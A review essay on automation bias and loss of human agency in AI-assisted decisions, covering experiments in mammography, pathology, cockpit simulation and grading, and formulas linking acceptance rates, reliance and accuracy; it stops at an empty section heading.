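# Automation Bias and Loss of Human Agency in Decisions Made with AI: Measurement and Thresholds

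## What automation bias and loss of agency mean, and why accuracy might explain them

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking other available evidence. A person who does this repeats the machine's errors. Psychologists described the problem in airline cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it among doctors, military cadets and people who label data. An *aid* is any system, from a warning light to a large AI model, that supplies a recommendation, score or alert for a decision that a person formally makes. A related worry is loss of agency, in which the person still signs off on decisions but no longer really makes them. Both problems matter to anyone who relies on human review to catch a machine's mistakes, and some researchers hope to measure them well enough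 to identify a point at which such review stops working.

### A mammogram with marks on it

In breast screening, for example, a radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A computer aid can outline the regions it scores as suspicious. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's National Health Service judge 60 mammograms without an aid, and the same 60 with an aid six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes.

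The researchers had deliberately included many of the aid's mistakes in the set. In 14 cases, the woman had cancer and the aid had missed it. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers without the aid and 39% with it. Missing a problem because the aid did not flag it is an *omission error*. The readers' eyes also settled on these images slightly less often with the aid than without it.

Another 14 women had no cancer, but the aid had marked their images. With the aid, readers recalled fewer of these women and correctly cleared 39% of them, up from 21% unaided. Following the marks would have led them to recall more. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one such image. Six of the ten readers marked a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did so with the aid, which had scored its own marks at 35 and 10 out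 of 100. The low scores may have reassured them. However, readers recalled fewer women in both groups of cases, so they may instead have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round.

Wrong suggestions influenced people much more in an earlier experiment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product. Sánchez (2026) gives the details in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong (planted mistakes like these are called *seeded errors*). Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and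 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice despite evidence that contradicts it, which here was the image itself.

Neither experiment shows how often such errors happen in a clinic, where aids fail far less often than they did in these test sets. Dratsch and colleagues compared right advice with wrong advice, so the gap they found combines the harm of the wrong suggestions with the help of the right ones.

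Both kinds of error count as automation bias only if contrary evidence existed. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that a pilot who follows a wrong instruction when no instrument contradicts it has made a mistake but has not shown bias. They add that a person with the right training must have been able to recognise the evidence as contradictory without unreasonable effort. An operator who misses such evidence because of an impossible workload therefore does not show automation bias.

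Experiments usually define automation bias less strictly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, counts every case of following incorrect advice as automation bias, and its design gave respondents no chance to make an omission error. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a measure captures what it is named after. A count of how often people follow wrong advice may include many cases where trusting the advice was sensible but it happened to be wrong.

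### Whose accuracy?

*Decision quality* means accuracy, which can be measured separately for the aid alone, the person alone, and the final joint decision. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half with the usual reference sources and half with those sources plus GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A joint decision shows *complementarity* when it is more accurate than either the person or the aid alone. The physicians using GPT-4 fell far short of this, and would have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

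Results from screening have been better. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists using an AI aid found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure of two human readings, and the reading workload fell by 44%. So an aid can improve joint decisions across a population even if its failure to flag some cancers leads readers to miss ones they would have caught alone, as Taib and colleagues' result suggests.

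Records of everyday decisions seldom contain all three accuracies. They tend to contain the *acceptance rate*, the share of recommendations that people follow, right or wrong, and the number of *overrides*, final decisions that differ from the recommendation. Researchers cannot use these figures to tell *overreliance*, which is following wrong advice, from *underreliance*, which is rejecting right advice. If researchers also record what the person thought before seeing the advice, they can count *negative consultations*, cases in which the advice turned a correct first judgment into a wrong one.

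### Three ways to lose a decision

*Human agency* is the part a person actually plays in a decision. It has three components: influence on the outcome, the ability to decide without the aid, and a sense of owning the decision. A radiologist, for example, can lose any one of these and keep the other two.

Suppose her clinic recalls exactly the women the aid flags, whatever she writes, and nobody has told her. She reads well and believes she is deciding, but she has no influence on who is recalled. A countersignature can satisfy a rule that requires a "human in the loop", as Sánchez observes, so an inspector might find nothing wrong.

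Now suppose the clinic does act on what she writes, but after ten years of working with the aid's marks, she can no longer find small tumours on an image without them. She may still overrule the aid often and for good reasons, because she knows things about the patient that nobody entered into the software. The decisions feel like hers, and they do determine what the clinic does, but she could not make them on a day when the system was down.

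She might also keep both her skill and her authority, and change the outcome for dozens of women a year, but still feel that she is clearing a machine's queue and that the computer makes the decisions.

Felt ownership is the hardest of the three to measure. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) found that people who told a computer to do something on their behalf had no immediate feeling of agency over the outcome. On reflection, however, they judged that they had caused it, provided that their instructions had been meaningful and specific. Survey answers could therefore depend on whether the question was about the feeling or the judgment. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), on creative work with AI, warns that felt agency is not a reliable guide to what a person contributed. It also separates ownership from control, since an artist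 may feel that a work is theirs without feeling that they produced it. Neither paper is about doctors, but both are reason enough not to measure influence with a questionnaire.

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) divide a decision-maker's autonomy within a field into skilled competence and the ability to form values that are genuinely their own. On their account, competence includes a sense of when to doubt, which decision aids tend to weaken because they fail without visible signs. An MRI technician can see that a patient has moved and that the image will be bad, but a radiologist usually has no comparable sign that an AI output is unreliable.

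### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. A radiologist using an aid shows the weak form, which they compare to negligence, if she never examines the part of the image that would have shown her the aid was mistaken. In the strong form, which they call deference, she sees the problem but follows the aid anyway, treating its judgment as more credible than her own simply because it comes from the aid.

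One can reasonably doubt that the strong form happens much. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a direct observation. In the study, 20 radiology residents read written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. When residents put a case in the correct diagnostic category despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the patient's next step to fit that estimate 19.4% of the time. They also reported much less confidence in the wrong estimates than in the right ones, so many of them sensed a problem. The 19.4% figure probably overstates deference somewhat, because residents chose the wrong next step in 16% of cases even when the estimate was right.

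A sceptic can reply that a person who is unsure and defers to a usually reliable system is being sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system can actually do, however confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy, but defers to a scoring system's high-risk label despite knowing that the system learned from data with few gig workers in it. This seems right about the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the system in that case. But if overtrust depends on how good the system is, then whether someone overtrusts it is still largely a question about its accuracy.

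Jovchevski and colleagues give several reasons why this kind of deference damages agency as well as producing errors, and they acknowledge the limits of each. A radiologist might see a lung nodule with irregular, spiky edges in a heavy smoker and conclude that it is probably not benign, but discharge the patient because the aid calls it benign. She is acting against her own belief, so her action is hard to describe as self-governed. This argument covers only people who were fairly sure of their own view. Another argument, for people who were unsure, concerns how their trust changes over time. One error is no reason to stop trusting an aid, but someone whose trust does not change as errors accumulate is no longer revising her beliefs in light of evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues write of thresholds beyond which this becomes hard to excuse, but they give no value for one.

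They argue more broadly that people may gradually stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide when an institution demands a written justification for every disagreement and none for agreement. They also hold that when lives are at stake, the person's role is to answer for the individual patient with reasons about that patient, and "the system is usually right" is not such a reason. They accept that deference can be rational when an aid is far better than people at a task that people cannot check.

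### Does accuracy explain it?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, is the closest thing to an official summary of the evidence. In the report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must account for their decisions. They are more tentative about autonomy. Researchers have no agreed definition of it for work with AI, and they have little data from real use or over long periods. The report does not settle what causes these effects, and there are at least three views on the cause.

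Accuracy is the obvious candidate explanation. Suppose that an aid is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a doctor on 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 questions in every 100, and the aid will be right on 19 of those. A doctor who always defers to the aid adopts four wrong answers that she would have avoided alone, but she gets 95 questions right instead of 80. If people respond sensibly to such odds, the two accuracies should predict how often they follow bad advice, and perhaps also how much of the decision remains theirs. One could then calculate a *threshold*, the value of a measured quantity at which a rule changes, such as the point where human review no longer counts as a safeguard. The explanation is testable because, if correct, it should have *predictive validity*, meaning that it forecasts results in data that nobody used to develop it.

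The rival view is that the result depends on attention, workload, screen design and institutions. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort, even though the quality of the suggestions was unchanged. Institutions can also affect whether people rely on a tool. Jovchevski and colleagues point to a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought that tools for scoring a defendant's risk were not very reliable but preferred to use them because they reduced the personal and professional risk of making the decision. If behaviour like this is common, a threshold calculated from accuracy in one hospital would fail in another.

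Agency may also be a separate question that accuracy figures cannot settle. If an aid were never wrong, nobody who followed it would make an error. Automation bias in the sense of inherited mistakes would disappear, and the radiologist could change the outcome only by making it worse. Whether she should still decide, or still be able to, depends on what the patient is owed and which human abilities are worth keeping. Buijsman and colleagues think that a programmer who can no longer code alone, but writes better software with an assistant than before, may have lost nothing that matters. They think losing control over one's decisions and values is much worse. A test of unaided skill could show the same drop in both cases.

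## Counting the errors an aid causes: cockpit simulations and pathologists

To count the errors an aid causes, a researcher has to know what people would have decided without it. The researcher can give the same task to a second group with no aid, or ask people for their own answer before they see the advice. To find out whether the errors depend on the advice coming from a machine, the researcher can also present the same bad advice as coming from a person.

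### The simulated cockpit

The comparison with an unaided group goes back to *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), a flight simulation study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with the same design and matching error rates in much more detail.

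Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, and this task took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all.

Half of the students also had an automated monitor, which announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. The researchers told these students that the monitor could fail in both ways, but that the map and gauges were always right. The other half worked from the map and gauges alone.

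The aided students missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for the unaided students. Both groups had to watch gauges while steering, so the difference must come from having the monitor.

The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students in Skitka's analysis followed all six, and one followed none. The unaided group had no instructions to follow, so Skitka gives no comparison figure for these commission errors.

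The monitor nevertheless improved the students' total score. On the 88 events it handled correctly, aided students gave 83.0 correct responses and unaided students 71.9. Over all 100 events, the scores were 88.7 and 83.7. Aided students therefore gave about eleven more correct responses where the monitor was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. The net benefit depends on how many failures the experimenters chose to include. If students behaved the same way with a worse monitor, these figures imply that it would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. This threshold is rough because the experiment used only one level of reliability, and people may well behave differently with a worse aid.

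The students did not simply copy the monitor, although their score of 88.7 was, as Skitka points out, almost exactly the same as the 88 events it got right. They failed to respond correctly to about five of the events it handled properly and avoided more than five of its twelve errors, so its accuracy does not fully explain the result. They also underestimated the monitor, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. The students who made more errors of both kinds tended to be those who said that the monitor let them off-load responsibility for the task.

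A follow-up with 144 other students is stronger evidence that the monitor's accuracy is not the whole explanation. The monitor again made six errors of each kind. Students with the usual training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, close to the 3.92 in the first experiment. Students whose training described omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed 2.59. The monitor was equally accurate for both groups, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference. Telling students they must verify every instruction had no detectable effect, nor did adding the word "Verify" to the screen or giving them a co-pilot. None of the measures Skitka tested, including the training, reduced omission errors.

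Aviation Today also describes an experiment with professional pilots, who may be more careful than students working for course credit. On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the pilots received a false engine-fire alert. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, then said in a questionnaire that such an alert was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

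### Recording the first answer

Comparing aided people with an unaided group shows how many extra errors an aid causes in total, but not who changed their mind. Some people who agree with wrong advice would have given the same wrong answer on their own, so counting every agreement with wrong advice overstates how many errors the aid caused.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields and favoured counting negative consultations instead. The researcher records each person's judgment before and after the advice, and counts the cases where a correct judgment became wrong. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), which contains a version of the review, calls this the clearest measure of automation bias because it leaves out people who were already wrong.

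Four studies with similar designs had reported such a count, at rates of 6% to 11% of cases. In the study with the lowest rate, doctors lost a correct diagnosis in 6% of cases after consulting the system and gained a correct one in 12%. In another, clinicians answered correctly 29% of the time before using the system and 50% afterwards, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong. Most of these studies reported the switches only incidentally and had no control for them, so Goddard did not pool the rates.

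The review's pooled estimate comes from comparisons with unaided groups instead. Across four healthcare studies, wrong computer output raised the relative risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). About 54% of decisions were wrong with the bad output and 42% without it, so the cases were hard even without the bad output. The estimate does not show whether the systems helped overall, because it covers only cases in which they were wrong. Three of the studies concerned the reading of electrocardiograms. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten drug orders, a rather different task from taking advice.

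### Pathologists and a 25% cutoff

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) applied the before-and-after count to pathology. Before a laboratory runs a genetic test on a tumour, someone has to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in the sample. If there are too few, the test may give a false negative. Pathologists usually make this estimate by eye, and they often disagree.

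The researchers recruited 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage in 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, in the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that made real mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, many of which came from collections unlike the one the researchers had trained it on.

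For the count of switches, an estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, since 25% is the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of 25%. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. The paper's automation bias rate of 7% is the 38 negative consultations divided by all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right.

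The AI still made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. Without a countdown, their error fell from 13.6 percentage points alone to 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Yet among the switches across the 25% line, experts lost nine more right answers than they gained. An aid can improve estimates without improving the decisions that depend on them. If the truth is 40%, an expert who moves from 60% to 45% makes a better estimate but the same decision about the test, while a smaller move in the wrong direction near 25% can change that decision.

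Time pressure did not change the number of negative consultations, which was 19 both with the countdown and without it. Their average error was larger under pressure, at 27.8 points against 19.4, but Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance, and with 19 widely scattered cases on each side it could easily be chance. They have firmer evidence that experts relied on the AI more when hurried. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate).

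A bigger problem with the 7% figure is that nobody made a second estimate without the AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% one week might well estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice. If the AI's estimate was 20% and the true value was 30%, the study would count this shift as a negative consultation. Rosbach and colleagues describe these errors as unlikely to occur without the system's input, but to show that, they needed a group that made both estimates without the AI. They could then have subtracted the rate at which that group made the same kind of shift from the 7%. The group would also have shown how much of the overall improvement came from practice, since the unaided round always came first.

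The AI probably did influence the experts. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The second figure may somewhat overstate the AI's influence, because a careful second look at an image would alone bring an expert closer to the truth, and therefore closer to any AI estimate that was also near the truth.

Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% lies within the 6% to 11% range reported in the older studies, and they take this as a sign that automation bias is fairly robust across settings. I am wary of reading much into the agreement.

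They also acknowledge that the size of the effect depends on the relative accuracy of the clinician and the AI. A rate calculated over all cases falls if the aid is seldom wrong or the person is seldom right at first, however readily people defer. Similar rates in different settings can therefore result from quite different behaviour, and because 7% is not a constant, it can't be the basis for a threshold.

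### The same wrong mark from a colleague

People also follow bad advice from other people. A comparison with an unaided group and a before-and-after count both measure the effect of receiving advice, but neither can show whether it matters that the advice came from a machine. To test that, researchers must keep the advice the same and change only its apparent source.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading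 system, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

A teacher who accepted the harsh mark would be three points from the fair one. On average, teachers ended up 1.39 points away when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points away when it was labelled as the algorithm's. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, Goulas et al. estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. With the lenient mark, the gaps were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the algorithm. This difference was not significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

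The machine label therefore mattered in only one direction of error. Even there, most of the gap was also present when the suggestion came from a colleague. The experiment cannot show how much of that part of the gap the suggestion caused, because every teacher saw a suggested mark and some may have had their own reasons for not giving exactly two points per correct answer.

The advice was equally wrong under both labels, so the aid's actual accuracy cannot explain the difference, but its perceived accuracy might. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh algorithm as competent. This explanation is less well supported than the main result, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after they had given their mark, and the paper reports that they rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's, even in the harsh case.

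A study can also combine the label with a before-and-after count. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish doctors to judge cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. The signal was equally accurate for everyone, but it was labelled as an AI prediction for some doctors and as the result of a dipstick test, which they use routinely, for others. This design separates distrust of AI from the caution a doctor might apply to any imperfect test.

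### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Anyone who sensibly defers to a good aid will sometimes give up a right answer, so a switch to a wrong answer need not be a sign of bias. The imagined doctor who always deferred to a more accurate aid made four new errors in every 100 cases, but the aid corrected 19 of her own.

The objection is right about the count of errors taken alone, but comparing that count with the number of corrections helps. The older study's result of 12% gained and 6% lost suggests that deference helped overall, while the pathologists' 29 gains and 38 losses do not. Even a poor balance does not prove that people were unreasonable to defer, since they may have had good reason to expect a better aid.

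One response is to define automation bias without blaming the user. *Automation bias* (Gadala, 2017) applies the term to any decision errors that people make with a tool and would not make without it. By this definition, the doctor's four errors are automation bias even if her policy is sensible. A hospital can use the definition to find out which new mistakes to expect, but errors counted this way don't show that its staff are deciding badly.

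To say that, a researcher needs a standard for how far the advice should have moved people. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how professional radiologists revised their beliefs after seeing AI predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's information as independent of their own when it was not. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance. Although these radiologists generally trusted the AI too little, someone who counted only negative consultations in such a group could find many and conclude the opposite.

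The objection is weaker against the cockpit experiment. The students knew that the gauges were always right, so however accurate the monitor was, they had no good reason to follow it over a gauge they had read. Those with the monitor steered no better than the unaided group and reported just as much effort, so there is no sign that skipping the gauges saved attention for steering. The Greek teachers likewise had a list of the correct answers in front of them. A pathologist, however, has only her own uncertain reading of the image to compare with the AI's estimate, so whether she was wrong to switch depends on how reliable she and the AI usually are.

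## Why the acceptance rate is not enough: formulas linking reliance to accuracy

The acceptance rate is the easiest thing to record about someone who works with an aid, because software can log it automatically and nobody needs to know which recommendations were right. But a doctor who accepts 87% of an aid's recommendations may be catching most of its mistakes or adding mistakes of her own. To find out which, researchers have to combine the acceptance rate with the aid's accuracy and, for some questions, with the doctor's judgment before she saw the advice.

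### Counting only the cases where advice could change the result

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, start from the before-and-after procedure for counting negative consultations. They then set aside every case in which the first judgment and the advice agreed. If a doctor and an aid both call a scan normal and she keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the aid or on herself. From the disagreements, they calculate two rates:

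- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice in which the person ends up right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice in which the person ends up right.

Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no decisions. The aid is right in 80 of them, she is right in 70 on her own, and their errors are unrelated. Her relative AI reliance is 75% and her relative self-reliance is 50%. She never changes an answer that the aid agrees with.

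| Her first judgment | The aid's advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 81 |

She ends up with 81 right answers, one more than the aid alone. She also has seven negative consultations, which make up 7% of all her cases but half of the 14 in which she was right at first and the aid was wrong. The 7% figure therefore understates how often wrong advice overturns her right answers. The pathologists' 7% rate has the same weakness.

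Suppose a more skilled doctor with a better aid has the same two reliance rates as the first doctor. She is right 80% of the time alone, and her aid is right 95% of the time. Her own judgment is right and the aid's advice is wrong in only four cases per 100, so she has two negative consultations instead of seven. Both doctors are equally likely to give up a right answer when the advice is wrong, but comparing their numbers of negative consultations would make the second seem much less prone to automation bias.

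The second doctor ends up with about 92 right answers, three fewer than her aid would get alone. The same behaviour gave the first doctor slightly better results than her less accurate aid. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the joint decisions show complementarity, and they set no fixed values for the two rates. Fixed values would not work, because the reliance needed to beat the aid varies. With self-reliance at 50%, the first doctor needs a relative AI reliance above 71%, and the second needs one above 89%.

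*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) points out a practical drawback of rates like these, which is that each uses only a small part of the data. For the second doctor, only four cases in 100 give any information about self-reliance. After 500 cases she would have 20 of them, and if she had kept her own answer in ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 73%. A better aid makes fewer errors, so it takes longer to learn whether its reviewer can resist them.

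Campagner and colleagues prefer an odds ratio that compares how often people give in to wrong advice with how often they rightly reject it, both as shares of all cases. They argue that the larger denominator can make the estimate more precise. The gain is probably small, because in the extra cases either the aid was right or the person was already wrong, so these cases contain no information about how people react when wrong advice contradicts their right answer.

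### What a 90% acceptance rate allows

In many workplaces the AI's advice appears together with the case, and nobody records the person's own judgment beforehand. For yes-or-no decisions made this way, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the range of joint accuracy that a given acceptance rate allows.

Take an aid that is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person who accepts 90 of its recommendations and overrides ten. Overriding right advice turns a correct decision into a wrong one. Overriding wrong advice does the opposite, since with only two options the alternative to a wrong answer must be right. It follows that:

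joint accuracy = the aid's accuracy + right overrides − wrong overrides

The person gets at most 80 + 10 = 90 decisions right, when all ten overrides fall on the aid's 20 errors, and at least 80 − 10 = 70, when all ten fall on its 80 right answers. A 90% acceptance rate is therefore compatible with any joint accuracy from 70% to 90%. A person who chose the ten at random would on average override two errors and eight right answers, and get 74% of decisions right. The first doctor in the example above accepted 87% of the advice and got 81 answers right, but with the same acceptance rate she could have gotten anywhere from 67 to 93 right.

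If a person overrides an aid more often than it errs, some of the overrides must be wrong. Suppose the aid is right in 80 of 100 cases and the person accepts its advice in 60. At most 20 of the 40 overrides can be right, so the person's accuracy can be at most 80%, the same as the aid's alone. If the acceptance rate is below 60%, the person is certain to do worse than the aid. In general, this threshold is twice the aid's accuracy minus 100%, so it is 80% for an aid that is right 90% of the time.

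This threshold follows from accuracy alone, so a hospital that knows its aid's accuracy could use it now. An acceptance rate below the threshold proves that the reviewers' decisions are less accurate than the aid's would be alone, but a higher rate does not show whether they are more or less accurate. There is also no upper limit past which review must be worthless, because someone who accepts 99% of recommendations may be catching one error in every 100 cases or causing one. The threshold also counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as equally bad, which few hospitals would accept.

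If the joint accuracy is also known, the same equation shows how often people overrode the aid rightly and wrongly. Schoeffer and colleagues apply it to a 2021 experiment by Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which the aid was right about 67% of the time. In one version, participants accepted 85.9% of its advice and got 61.5% of decisions correct. They must have overridden wrong advice in 4.1% of all decisions and right advice in 10.0%.

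Schoeffer and colleagues define overreliance as an acceptance rate higher than the aid's accuracy, so they conclude that these participants overrelied on the aid. That label is odd, because the participants would have scored higher by accepting everything. An acceptance rate equal to the aid's accuracy is ideal only for someone who can spot every error. A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong does best, on average, by always accepting it, as long as the aid is right more than half the time.

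Such a person can still beat the aid by luck. Suppose an aid is right in 60 of 100 cases and the person overrides five of its recommendations at random. The person will do better than the aid if at least three of those five recommendations were wrong, which Schoeffer and colleagues calculate happens about 31% of the time. So a small study that reports complementarity after a handful of overrides is weak evidence that people can spot the aid's mistakes.

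### How often people follow advice, and which advice they follow

Confusion like that over Liu's participants is common. People working with an aid often do worse than the aid alone, which suggests that they follow it too little, yet many of the errors in these experiments come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this by separating how often people follow the aid from how well they choose when to follow it.

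Reliance here means the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the aid. The first doctor disagreed with her aid in 38 cases and followed it in 25, so her reliance was 66%. Guo and colleagues compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own judgment and the advice. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right in that kind of case and picks the more likely one.

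They then imagine the same ideal decision-maker under one constraint: she must follow the aid exactly as often as the real person did, but she may choose in which cases. The resulting drop in her performance is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the aid too often or too seldom. The remaining gap between her and the real person is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the aid in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express both losses as a share of the largest possible gain from combining the two sources over always following the more accurate one.

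For the doctor in the example, suppose the evidence is always enough to tell which answer is right. The ideal decision-maker would follow the aid in the 24 cases where only it was right, keep the doctor's answer in the 14 where only she was right, and get 94 cases right in total. Always following the aid gives 80 right answers, so the possible gain is 14. If the ideal decision-maker had to follow the aid 25 times, as the doctor did, one more answer would be wrong, leaving 93 right. The doctor got 81 right. Her reliance loss is therefore 1/14 of the possible gain (94 − 93 = 1), and her discrimination loss is 12/14 (93 − 81 = 12).

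This doctor already follows the aid about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases, so telling her to trust it slightly less would barely help.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an aid about as accurate as they were. The joint answers were more accurate than either alone, but explaining the advice did not improve them further. Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had encouraged overreliance. The reanalysis showed that people did follow the aid more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of their shortfall relative to the ideal came from following the aid on the wrong questions.

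The comparison can also show that an experiment is unsuitable. In 2019, Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with an aid that was much better at the task than they were. Guo and colleagues calculated that even the ideal decision-maker would gain very little from the participants' own judgments. The participants could therefore hardly have shown complementarity, whatever screen design or explanation the researchers gave them.

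The method's weak point is its estimate of how well an ideal decision-maker would do. A person could not detect some of an aid's errors, and nobody should be faulted for missing those. To know how many there are, a researcher would need many near-identical cases, but each exam question or hotel review is close to unique. The main estimates are therefore based on an ideal decision-maker with near-perfect knowledge of the answers, which exaggerates how well anyone could do. Guo and colleagues also ran a more cautious version that groups similar cases, and report that it confirmed their conclusions. Even so, the size of a discrimination loss is less certain than its direction. The method also applies only when people choose either their own answer or the aid's, so it does not yet cover a pathologist who settles on a percentage between the two.

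### High agreement with little influence

Clinicians can have a high acceptance rate even when the aid has almost no influence on them. Campagner and colleagues analysed four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an aid's output, and then made a final diagnosis. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, but their descriptions of the four studies add up to 314 people.

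The influence index is the agreement between the clinicians' final decisions and the aid, beyond what chance would produce, minus the same figure for their first decisions. An index of zero means that seeing the advice brought the clinicians no closer to it.

| Study | Final agreement with the aid | Decisions changed | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 8% | 0.13 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
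| Spine X-rays | 72% | 24% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 6% | 0.00 |

The X-ray and MRI studies had almost the same agreement rate, but the X-ray study had the highest influence and the MRI study had the lowest. In the MRI study, 12 radiologists were right 79% of the time alone, and the simulated aid was right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the aid's, the radiologists would have agreed with it on about 67% of the scans without seeing its advice. Two independent readers with that accuracy would therefore have produced most of the observed 71% agreement, but an inspector who saw that figure might think the radiologists relied heavily on the aid.

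Neither extreme value in the table is very reliable. An index of zero for MRI is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by specialism and type of advice, where the index ranges from 0.04 to 0.15. The advice probably had a small influence. The X-ray result comes from only 84 decisions, made by seven orthopaedists who judged 12 images each.

High agreement can also include shared mistakes. In the ECG study, clinicians were right 56% of the time before seeing the advice, and the aid was right 70% of the time. When their final answer matched the aid's, both were wrong 27% of the time.

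The MRI radiologists rejected correct advice several times as often as they used it to correct a mistake. Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to make them more aware of the technology's potential, but this may gain them little. The aid was only one percentage point more accurate than the radiologists, so deferring to it in every disagreement would have gained them about one correct reading in 100. A campaign would help much more if it taught them to recognise the scans on which the aid was likely to be right and they were likely to be wrong.

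### Asking people whether they trust the aid

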